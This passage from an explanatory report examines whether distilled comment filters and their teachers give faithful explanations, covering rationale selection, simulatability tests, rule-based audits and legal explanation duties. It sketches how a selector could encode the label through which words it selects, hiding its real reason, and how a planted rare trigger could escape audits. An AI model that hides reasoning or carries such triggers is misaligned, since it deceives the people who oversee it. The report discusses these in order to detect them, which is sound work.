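Another design, used by Lei and colleagues, guarantees part of the link between the rationale and the answer. A selector picks words from the input as the rationale, and a predictor sees only those words when it predicts the label. The two are difficult to train together because the selector relies on the predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor relies on the selector for useful words to learn from. This training is especially difficult with small networks.

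Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, help a small student by having it learn from a larger teacher's selections. Their method, REKD, works as follows:

1. The student's selector reads the whole text and gives each token a probability of selection.
2. A random draw based on these probabilities produces a mask of 1s and 0s, and zeros replace every token that the mask leaves out.
3. The student's predictor labels the text from what remains.
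4. Training compares the student's selections and label probabilities with those of the teacher.

The loss combines the student's own task with imitation of the teacher:

L = α · L_own + (1 − α) · [λ · Σ KL(selections) + T² · KL(labels)]

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The sum covers every token in the text. L_own penalises wrong labels and selections that are longer or shorter than a target length. The weights α and λ set the balance between the terms, and T is a temperature like the one in Hinton and colleagues' method. T starts at 5, so the student first learns the teacher's rough preferences, and falls to 0.1, where the selections become nearly definite.

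For film reviews, Dai and Goebel used a standard BERT model as the teacher and two smaller versions as students. They cut the reviews to 256 tokens and set a target of selecting 10% of them, typically about 26 tokens. In one review, a small student trained without a teacher selected criticism of a television adaptation and misjudged the reviewer's opinion of the film. The same student trained with REKD selected better words and predicted the correct label. Dai and Goebel report that the method improved students' predictions on film reviews and on two sets of images, where students select image patches instead of words.

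A small model can learn to reproduce a teacher's written reasons without using them to reach its answer. If it instead learns to select the same words from the input as the teacher, its predictor has to work from those words. Dai and Goebel therefore say this design guarantees that the model uses the selected features for its prediction.

The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which reads the whole comment and can pass on information through which words it selects. Suppose the selector has learned to recognise abuse. It could select the first word of every abusive comment and the last word of every acceptable one. The predictor could learn this code and label comments correctly from words such as "the" and "today". The label would depend on the selected word, but nobody could tell from that word why the selector had classed the comment as abusive. In REKD the predictor also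 receives the positions of the selected tokens, which would make such a code easier to use. If the teacher had developed a code, the student could learn it along with the teacher's other selection patterns.

A code can be less obvious than this. The selector might base its judgement on "you" but select an insult whenever it finds one, because insults also help the predictor. The moderator would then see a reasonable selection that omitted the word the selector had responded to. To check for this, an engineer could change "you" to "they", keep the insult, and see whether the selection or the label changes. She could also give the selected words to a separate classifier that was never trained with the selector. If this classifier did much worse than the filter's own predictor, the filter would probably be using something in the selection other than the ordinary meaning of the words.

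## Whether the large model's explanation can stand in for the small model's

A filter's own rationales may be unreliable, and a filter that outputs only labels has none. The news site still has the large model that taught the filter. When a commenter appeals, the site could send the blocked comment to the large model and pass on the reason it writes, which would cost little if appeals are rare. The argument for doing this is that the filter learned from the large model, so the large model's reasons explain the filter too. That argument has three premises:

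- The filter and the large model give the comment the same label.
- They give it that label for the same reasons.
- The large model's stated reasons are its real ones.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models' explanations often omitted a hint that had changed the answer, which casts doubt on the large model's stated reasons. Even if those reasons were always the real ones, they would explain the filter's label only if the filter gave the same label for the same reasons.

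### How closely students match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often students gave the same top answer as their teachers on new inputs. They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained the students only on the teachers' soft targets. When the teacher combined five networks, the best of several training recipes reached 86% agreement. When the teacher and student were single networks of the same design, agreement stayed below 80%. Agreement passed 99% on the easier task of recognising handwritten digits with a small network.

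A student with the same design as its teacher could match it perfectly by having the same parameters, but training does not find them. In a test with smaller networks, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training images after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000. It came close to full agreement only when it started from parameters fairly near the teacher's final ones. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass from teacher to student when both start from the same parameters. In this test, however, a shared starting point made no difference to agreement, which was 77% on new images either way.

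Distillation does not account for all of this agreement. Stanton and colleagues also compared each teacher with a student that had learned from a different, independently trained teacher. That student often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as the first teacher's own student did, which is another reason to compare fidelity with a baseline.

Developers do not always want a student to agree more with its teacher. When the two had the same design and the student was trained on little distillation data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, and adding data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. A developer who picks the most accurate student may therefore pick one that the teacher's explanations fit less well. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never matched their teachers completely, although those that gained more from distillation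 tended to agree with them more.

A filter chooses between only two labels, so it should agree with its teacher more often than a network that chooses among 100. Suppose they agree on 930 of 1,000 comments. On the other 70, the large model's explanation would support the opposite label, so a commenter who appealed might receive a good explanation of why the blocked comment was acceptable. The site can catch these cases by comparing the two labels before it sends an explanation. However, this check can't show whether two models that agree on a comment do so for the same reasons.

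### Whether students inherit their teachers' reasons

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, compared which combinations of words influenced teachers and students. They masked the words of an instruction in different combinations and recorded a score v for how strongly each model favoured the correct response. The effect of a set of words S, called an interaction, is

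I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in S and T. For two words, this is the score with both visible, minus the two scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither visible.

Suppose the filter's "abusive" score is 3 for "You clown", −0.5 for "clown" alone, −1.5 for "you" alone and −2 when both words are masked. The interaction between the two words is 3 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 2, or 3. By itself, "clown" raises the score by 1.5 and "you" raises it by 0.5, and together they add another 3. A rationale that cited only "clown" would leave out most of the effect.

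Wang and colleagues took the strongest 10% of the teacher's interactions and calculated what share of them were also among the student's strongest 10%. Two random selections would overlap by 10% on average. The table gives the overlap before distillation and the range of overlaps after distillation with six methods.

| Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 19.8% | 23.1–27.0% |
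| OPT, 13 billion | OPT, 1.3 billion | 22.0% | 21.5–26.5% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | LLaMA, 7 billion | 21.4% | 21.6–31.6% |

After distillation, the teacher's and student's strongest interactions overlapped more in 17 of the 18 cases, and Wang and colleagues conclude that students selectively learn their teachers' strongest interactions. But the effect is small. Even in the best case, only 32% of the teacher's strongest interactions were also among the student's strongest, and two thirds of that overlap existed before distillation. The comparison also did not include a student given ordinary fine-tuning on the same task without a teacher, so some of the increase may come from learning the task.

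Students shared more of their teachers' interactions between a few words than of those involving at least a third of the words. So a large model's reason may be more likely to hold for the filter if it depends on one or two words rather than the whole comment.

Students' written reasoning can also differ from their teachers'. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smallest models' average performance by up to 10%, but students that did well did not always reproduce their teachers' reasoning steps. On mathematics, students' accuracy did not correlate significantly with how often they gave their teachers' answers. The paper measured how similar the reasoning was using BLEU, a score for how many short runs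 of words two texts share. A student that gives its teacher's reason in different words scores low on BLEU, while one that copies the teacher's phrases scores high even if its answers don't depend on them. The BLEU results are therefore stronger evidence about the students' wording than about what their answers depend on.

Developers can also train a student model directly to rely on reasons similar to its teacher's. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) did this for image classifiers with attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image contributes to the output. Students trained to match the teacher's maps preserved them better and also made better predictions. *Good Teachers Explain* (2024) reports higher accuracy and agreement with the teacher when training also rewards the student for explanations similar to the teacher's.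 An engineer who trained her filter this way would have more reason to think that it responds to the same words as the large model, but she would still need evidence that the large model's written rationales name those words.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

A commenter may not care which model a reason comes from if it correctly predicts how the filter would treat a reworded comment. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how well explanations support such predictions. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The test has four steps:

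1. A model answers a question about one record and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar record from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and predicts what the first model will answer to the second question.
4. The predictor does this again with the explanation added.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets and averaged the results of five predictors. The records in each pair differed in at most two features. Because both were real records, the changed questions did not describe medically impossible patients, as artificial edits sometimes do. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, divides the simple gain in the predictor's accuracy by the error that remained without the explanation:

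NSG = (Acc with explanation − Acc without) / (1 − Acc without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes 10 of the 30 points of error, so the NSG is 33%. A rise from 90% to 93.3% gives the same score. Dividing by the initial error avoids penalising explanations of models that are already easy to predict.

All 18 models' explanations of their own answers helped the predictors, with an average NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. The benefit ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit to 42.8% for diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the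 men.

#### Replacing a model's explanation with an outsider's

An explanation might help the predictor only because it describes how any sensible model would treat the case. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation from the three strongest models in each family with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The last column of the table gives the NSG of the replacement explanations divided by the NSG of the model's own.

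| Family | Own explanations | Outsiders' explanations | Share of the gain that outsiders supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

An outside model's explanation was nearly as useful as the model's own, which is encouraging for a site that wants to help commenters reword their posts. But this also means that most of the gain is possible without access to the model being explained. The explanation "It insults another reader" helps predict the decisions of almost any competent filter. An engineer looking for her filter's peculiarities, such as a sensitivity to the word "you", needs information that would not fit every other filter equally well.

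The model's own explanations had a small advantage in every family. If predictors start at 70% accuracy, they reach 80.8% with GPT-5's own explanations and 79.5% with those of outside models, a difference of about 13 correct predictions per thousand. Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to models' privileged knowledge of themselves. It also appeared for Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning trace that their explanations could draw on. However, the outside models were explaining their own answers and had not studied how the model being predicted answered other questions. An engineer with thousands of the filter's past decisions might close the gap.

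These outside models had not taught the models whose explanations they replaced. A teacher might do better, because its student could have learned some of its habits. The student's own explanations might also be easier to improve on, since students are usually small. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, and 15.1% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's explanations misled every predictor, compared with 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. If a large model's reasons predicted a small filter's decisions better than the filter's own reasons did, that might simply be because the filter explains itself badly.

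One model's chain of thought can also help predict another model's answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would answer a second question about a passage. A chain of thought from one of the other two models improved the predictions 79% to 98% as much as the model's own did. The published prompts give GPT-5-mini the questions but not the passage, so part of the improvement probably comes from facts in the passage that any model's reasoning would repeat.

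### When an open model can explain a closed one

Researchers often study an open model in the hope of understanding a closed one, whose internal states only its developer can see. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, examined when this works. They call the open model a surrogate, although nobody has fitted it to imitate the closed one. They propose four measures:

- **Prediction fidelity** compares how strongly two models favour one answer over another.
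- **Attribution fidelity** compares how much that preference changes when the researchers delete a sentence or a word.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares internal signals, such as where the models direct their attention and how their internal states shift after a deletion.
- **Cross-level fidelity** measures how well one model's internal signals predict how the other's preference responds to deletions.

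For questions with two possible answers, each measure is a squared correlation. A score of 1 means that one model's values perfectly predict the other's after rescaling, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Attribution fidelity is especially relevant to the filter because it tests whether two models use the same evidence without relying on what either model writes about itself.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the median prediction fidelity among eleven models was 0.718. Attribution fidelity was 0.451 when the team deleted sentences and 0.168 when it deleted single words. These figures suggest that models agree more on answers than on the evidence for them, but part of the agreement on answers arises because the models often know the correct one. When the team analysed the questions separately by correct answer, prediction fidelity was 0.498 and attribution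 fidelity 0.428 for yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 for no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity was higher than prediction fidelity. High overall agreement on answers is therefore a poor guide to whether two models use the same evidence, but these results don't show that they usually use different evidence.

Similar internal signals were no better a guide. Attention patterns were much the same across open models (median fidelity 0.904), but one model's attention predicted almost none of another's responses to deletions (0.002).

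The results also depended heavily on the pair of models. Attribution fidelity ranged from 0.031 to 0.826, and the highest value was for two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. This makes it plausible that a teacher and a student from the same family would rely on more of the same evidence than unrelated models do, though the engineer would have to measure this for her own pair.

Chlenski and colleagues also looked for signs that a substitute is reliable. They used Qwen 2.5-14B to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of questions where one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, it picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing by word overlap and 29% for chance. Qwen was right 47% of the time on the remaining questions. Its confidence in its answer did not help identify the reliable cases. If the same holds for comments, the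 large model's reason is a safer guide to the filter when one phrase clearly decides the large model's label.

### Students trained to predict their teachers

Hong and Roth also trained students, but used them to evaluate explanations of the teachers. Each student was a copy of Qwen2.5-3B that learned to reproduce a larger model's answers. Some copies trained only on the answers, and others also trained on the larger model's explanations, with a loss like the one Hsieh and colleagues used.

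All the students then answered new questions without seeing an explanation, and the researchers counted how many answers matched the teacher's. The student therefore replaces the reader in a simulatability test, and the gain from explanations measures how much they helped the student learn to predict the teacher.

Training on chains of thought raised exact matches by 15.3 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 3.3 points for Mistral-7B. The team also tested explanations quoting the sentence that most influenced the teacher's answer. Reading these improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 points, but training on them changed the students' exact matches by at most 1 point in either direction.

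*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies the same idea to translation. It feeds attribution maps from a teacher model into a student model and measures how closely the student reproduces the teacher's translations. Two kinds of map raised the BLEU score by 20 to 30 points.

In both experiments, a better score is evidence that the explanations help predict the teacher's answers, but not evidence about how the student reaches its own. A filter trained this way might agree with the large model more often and still react to the word "you" where the rationales mention insults. Rationales from an unrelated model might have helped as much.

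### Testing the large model's reasons on the filter

To find out whether the large model's reasons explain the filter, the engineer has to make the filter's decisions the thing that an observer predicts. Wang and colleagues and Ramesh and colleagues studied real teachers and students, but they compared the two models' interactions or wording and did not have an observer use a teacher's reasons to predict its student. The engineer could adapt Mayne and colleagues' test by collecting comments that the filter and the large model label alike, rewording each one, and having a predictor guess the filter's new label. The results might look like this:

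| Reason given to the predictor | Correct predictions | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | |
| From an unrelated model | 79% | 30% |
| From the large model that taught the filter | 80% | 33% |
| From the filter | 81% | 37% |

With these invented figures, the large model's reasons would be worth showing to commenters. But an unrelated model's reasons would produce nine of the ten points gained, so at most one point could come from the fact that the large model taught the filter.

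She would also have to test the reasons one at a time. If one reason in the large model's explanation is the phrase "fence post", she can delete those words and run both models again. If the large model's score for "abusive" falls and the filter's stays the same, the reason may be true of the large model but does not explain why the filter blocked the comment.

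## Clear explanations, accurate explanations and the work of inspection

A news site could choose between explanations by asking readers which they prefer. Readers could judge whether an explanation is easy to follow and seems to fit the comment, but they wouldn't know whether the filter would have allowed the comment without the insult cited in the explanation, because they would have seen only one version of the comment and one decision.

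### What raters judge

*Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model* (Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how training methods affect a student model's accuracy and people's opinion of its explanations. The teacher, LLaMA-2-13B, received multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA with the correct answers and explained each answer. For one set of training data, it also criticised its own explanations and rewrote them. The students were T5 models with 220 million and 770 million parameters.

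Some student models learned answers and explanations as separate tasks, in Hsieh and colleagues' format. Others had counterfactual training like SCOTT's, in which a student also learns to give a wrong answer after an explanation that supports that answer. The rest were trained both ways. The table compares each method with counterfactual training alone.

| Training | Accuracy, 220M student | Accuracy, 770M student | Average rating (out of 5) |
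|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | +12.7 points | +6.2 points | +0.14 |
| Both methods | +7.9 points | +6.5 points | +0.11 |
| Both methods, rewritten explanations | +10.3 points | +4.3 points | +0.28 |

Training on separate tasks produced the most accurate small student and a large student within 0.3 points of the most accurate large one. The students that learned from rewritten explanations got the highest ratings, but rewriting lowered the large student's accuracy by 2.2 points. A developer who chose a student by its ratings would have picked a less accurate one.

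The ratings came from 117 people, who each scored 12 explanations on a five-point scale. They judged whether each explanation was plausible, understandable, complete, satisfying and contrastive, meaning that it justified the chosen answer over the others. The training methods differed reliably only on completeness and contrastiveness, and the differences were small. A random contrastiveness rating of the best-rated student would be higher than one of the worst-rated student about 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no difference between them.

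The raters' backgrounds mattered about as much as the training method. Women gave ratings 0.25 lower than men, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst training methods. People with university degrees gave ratings 0.36 lower than people whose highest qualification was A-levels or similar. How a model reaches its answer doesn't depend on who rates the explanation, so these ratings partly reflect differences among the raters.

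The ratings measure only how the text reads, since the participants couldn't see how the student would answer a changed question. Hendriks and colleagues included only explanations of questions that the students had answered correctly, so that wrong answers wouldn't affect the ratings. This makes the comparison of writing quality fairer, but it leaves out explanations of wrong answers, which can do the most harm when they are convincing.

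They see their results as contradicting the SCOTT paper's claims for counterfactual training, because that method got the lowest ratings. But the SCOTT team scrambled students' rationales to see whether the answers changed, and a student can depend heavily on a rationale that people find incomplete. Ratings and tests of behaviour have given different results elsewhere too. Users of GloVE's rules rated them as more useful but were no better at predicting the judge, and the reasoning traces that trained students best were the ones raters found hardest to follow.

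### Picking out the steps that matter

A reader might still hope to find the important part of a rationale by reading it closely. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on chains of thought for mathematics problems. Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they tracked the chance of the model's final answer as its reasoning grew, and they took the change at each step as that step's importance:

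A = P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

They estimated each probability by having the model continue 50 times from that point. For the comment filter, suppose 26 of 50 continuations end in "block" when they start just before the sentence "This is aimed at another reader", and 47 of 50 do when they start just after it. The sentence's importance is then 0.94 − 0.52, or 0.42.

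Two steps in one geometry solution had almost the same wording. Each raised the possibility of a mistake, the first in the problem setup and the second in the coordinates of a point. The first step did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a sign error and increased that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

The main results are for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with its long reasoning mode off. It wrote ten solutions to each of 180 problems. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential. They then had other language models read the text and rate each step's importance. Noise in the measurements limited how well any judge could rank the steps, but even the best judge fell far short of that limit. Models fine-tuned for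 the task, called critics, did better. The table shows how many of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, on held-out problems from the datasets used in training.

| Steps | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' top 0.5% | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Estimated ceiling, given measurement noise | about 61% | 72% |

An inspector with little time could therefore use such a critic to find where a wrong solution went wrong, but in a correct solution most of the steps it flagged would be false leads. The advantage on wrong solutions may be partly superficial, because the consequential step there is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

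All the judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would do. A step can be necessary and still score zero. If the model works out the same sub-result in every continuation, writing that result down doesn't change the chance of the answer, even though the answer depends on it. Each continuation also contains fresh reasoning, so a chance that stays near 100% shows that the model reliably reaches the answer, but not that it could do so without any reasoning.

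The measure can still detect influences that don't appear in the text. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B used its long reasoning mode to judge whether people behaved badly in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, the model gave it 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained a consequential step. An engineer could run the same check on the filter's rationales. If a tag showing many user reports makes "block" almost certain before the filter writes anything, resampling will show that none of the rationale's sentences changed the decision. Rationales for easy decisions may lack a consequential sentence even without a tag, since fewer solutions to the easier problem sets had one.

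### Auditing the filter with a rule

An inspector can also work from a distilled rule, provided she treats it as a prediction to check. Suppose the engineer has fitted the rule "block a comment if it contains an insult or a threat" to the filter's past decisions. She draws 10,000 new comments at random and gets these results, which are invented:

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rule blocks | 1,300 | 400 |
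| Rule allows | 700 | 7,600 |

The rule's fidelity is 89%, which leaves 1,100 decisions unexplained. A rule that allowed every comment would match 80% of decisions, so 89% is less impressive than it looks. The overall figure also doesn't show how the disagreements are distributed. The rule fails to predict 700 of the filter's 2,000 decisions to block a comment, or 35%, and those are the decisions that commenters will ask about.

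Of the 700 comments that only the filter blocks, 420 contain "you" at least three times, as do 760 of the 7,600 that both the filter and the rule allow. So when a comment contains no insult or threat, the filter blocks it 36% of the time if it has three or more "you"s and 4% of the time otherwise. This is a strong sign of an unwanted cue, but adding the cue to the rule would correct 420 disagreements and create 760 new ones, lowering the rule's fidelity to 85.6%. A program that selects rules by fidelity would reject the addition, and the engineer would find the cue only by reading the cases that the rule gets wrong.

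**The filter's errors need a separate check.** Moderators label all 10,000 comments and disagree with the filter on 900. The rule also disagrees with the filter on 540 of these, so the engineer has already read them. The rule makes the same mistake as the filter on the other 360, which she would have missed if she had read only the comments where the rule and the filter disagree. Of those 360, 200 quote an insult to condemn it. The rule describes this fault well because, like the filter, it ignores who is insulting whom. Overall, the rule predicts 94% of the filter's correct decisions and 40% of its mistakes.

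To test the rule, the engineer picks 500 of the 1,300 comments that both the rule and the filter block, and removes the insult or threat from each, changing as little else as possible. The rule now allows all 500, but the filter allows only 310. When she instead rewrites an unrelated phrase in the original comments, the filter changes its decision on just 20. Insults and threats therefore do affect the filter, though not always in the way the rule implies. If the 500 are typical, removing the insult or threat would reverse the filter's decision on only about 800 of the 1,300 comments, or 40% of the 2,000 that the filter blocks.

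The filter still blocks 190 comments, but the insult may have played a part in those blocks too. A comment might contain both an insult and several "you"s, either of which would be enough to get it blocked. To find out, she would have to remove the insult alone, the "you"s alone, and then both.

The engineer's report should present the rule together with the 11% it leaves unexplained, the 35% of blocks it fails to predict, and the result of the edits. A manager who received only the rule and its 89% fidelity might tell commenters that they can avoid a block by leaving out insults and threats. That advice would be wrong for the people who wrote those 700 comments.

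#### Faults that an audit finds and misses

An audit like this is good at finding crude shortcuts that affect many decisions, such as the filter's reaction to "you". It can also find cues the site would not want the filter to use, such as dialect, if the rule doesn't mention them and they cause enough disagreements for someone to notice a pattern.

Rare triggers are much harder to find. Suppose the filter allows any comment that contains a certain string of characters, and one comment in 100,000 contains it. The chance that the sample includes no such comment is

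(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90

so nine audits in ten would never encounter the trigger. Even if the engineer knew what to look for and found no examples, she could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 comments in 10,000 contain it. On a site with a million comments a month, that could still be almost 300. If someone planted the trigger deliberately, it might not appear in any comment until that person used it.

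The audit can also miss a cue that usually occurs with the one the rule names. Suppose a comment says "you idiot", and the engineer replaces both words with "I disagree". If the filter then allows the comment, the rule about insults seems to pass, but the filter may have been responding to "you". She can test the two cues separately only if she has thought of both. Rewriting a comment to remove an insult may also remove the dialect it was written in, and she might not notice the second change.

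### Reasons that the law requires

In US consumer lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific reasons or say that the applicant has a right to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of its official interpretation of the regulation, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor".

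This is close to a limited requirement of faithfulness. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But it must disclose every factor that was actually a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see its relevance. The CFPB gives "age of automobile" as an example. Hendriks and colleagues' participants might have rated that reason low for plausibility, but a lender that had relied on it would have to state it.

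Lenders often give reasons by ticking boxes on a sample form. Ticking a listed reason does not satisfy the requirement if the lender didn't use that factor, according to the copy of Regulation B on CustomsMobile, a website that last checked it for updates on August 24, 2026. The CFPB said in earlier guidance that this duty holds even when a black-box model makes the reasons hard to identify. The duty to be accurate is in the official interpretation itself, so it doesn't depend on that guidance.

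A lender that uses a points-based scorecard can calculate its reasons for rejecting an applicant. One method that the CFPB accepts compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who barely passed. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for length of residence, 30 for existing debts and 50 for income, and the averages are 35, 40 and 48. The applicant is 25 points below average on residence and 10 below on debts, but above average on income, so the lender would give length of residence and existing debts as its reasons.

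A neural network doesn't assign points in this way, so a lender might fit a scorecard to the network's decisions and take its reasons from the scorecard. Those reasons would then describe the scorecard's calculation. Suppose the network relies on an applicant's postcode, and people in some postcodes move house more often. The scorecard could match most of the network's decisions by using length of residence, and the lender would give applicants a clear and believable reason that the network didn't use.

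The official interpretation also covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. The reasons they give must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the lender must give the factors that the officer reviewed. The comment doesn't mention distilled models, but the same principle suggests that a lender that uses a small distilled model to refuse an applicant can't simply give reasons taken from the original large model.

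#### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

European law has a broader but less specific duty. Under the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements, from the organisation that used the system. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

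Unlike the US rule, Article 86 covers the AI system's role in the procedure, which matters when a person makes the final decision. But it has no equivalent of the US wording about factors "actually considered or scored". An explanation that named the wrong factors would probably fail to give the main elements of the decision, but the article sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the model's computation. An organisation that tests its explanations only on readers can show that they are clear, but not that they name the right elements.

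It is unclear whether someone refused a loan today could rely on the right in Article 86 before December 2027. The AI Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and kept the general date, so formally it already applies, but the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part.

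Another provision may limit the right for longer. The amended Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Read literally, the provision would let a bank keep using an existing credit model without having to give applicants an explanation under Article 86, as long as it didn't significantly redesign the model.
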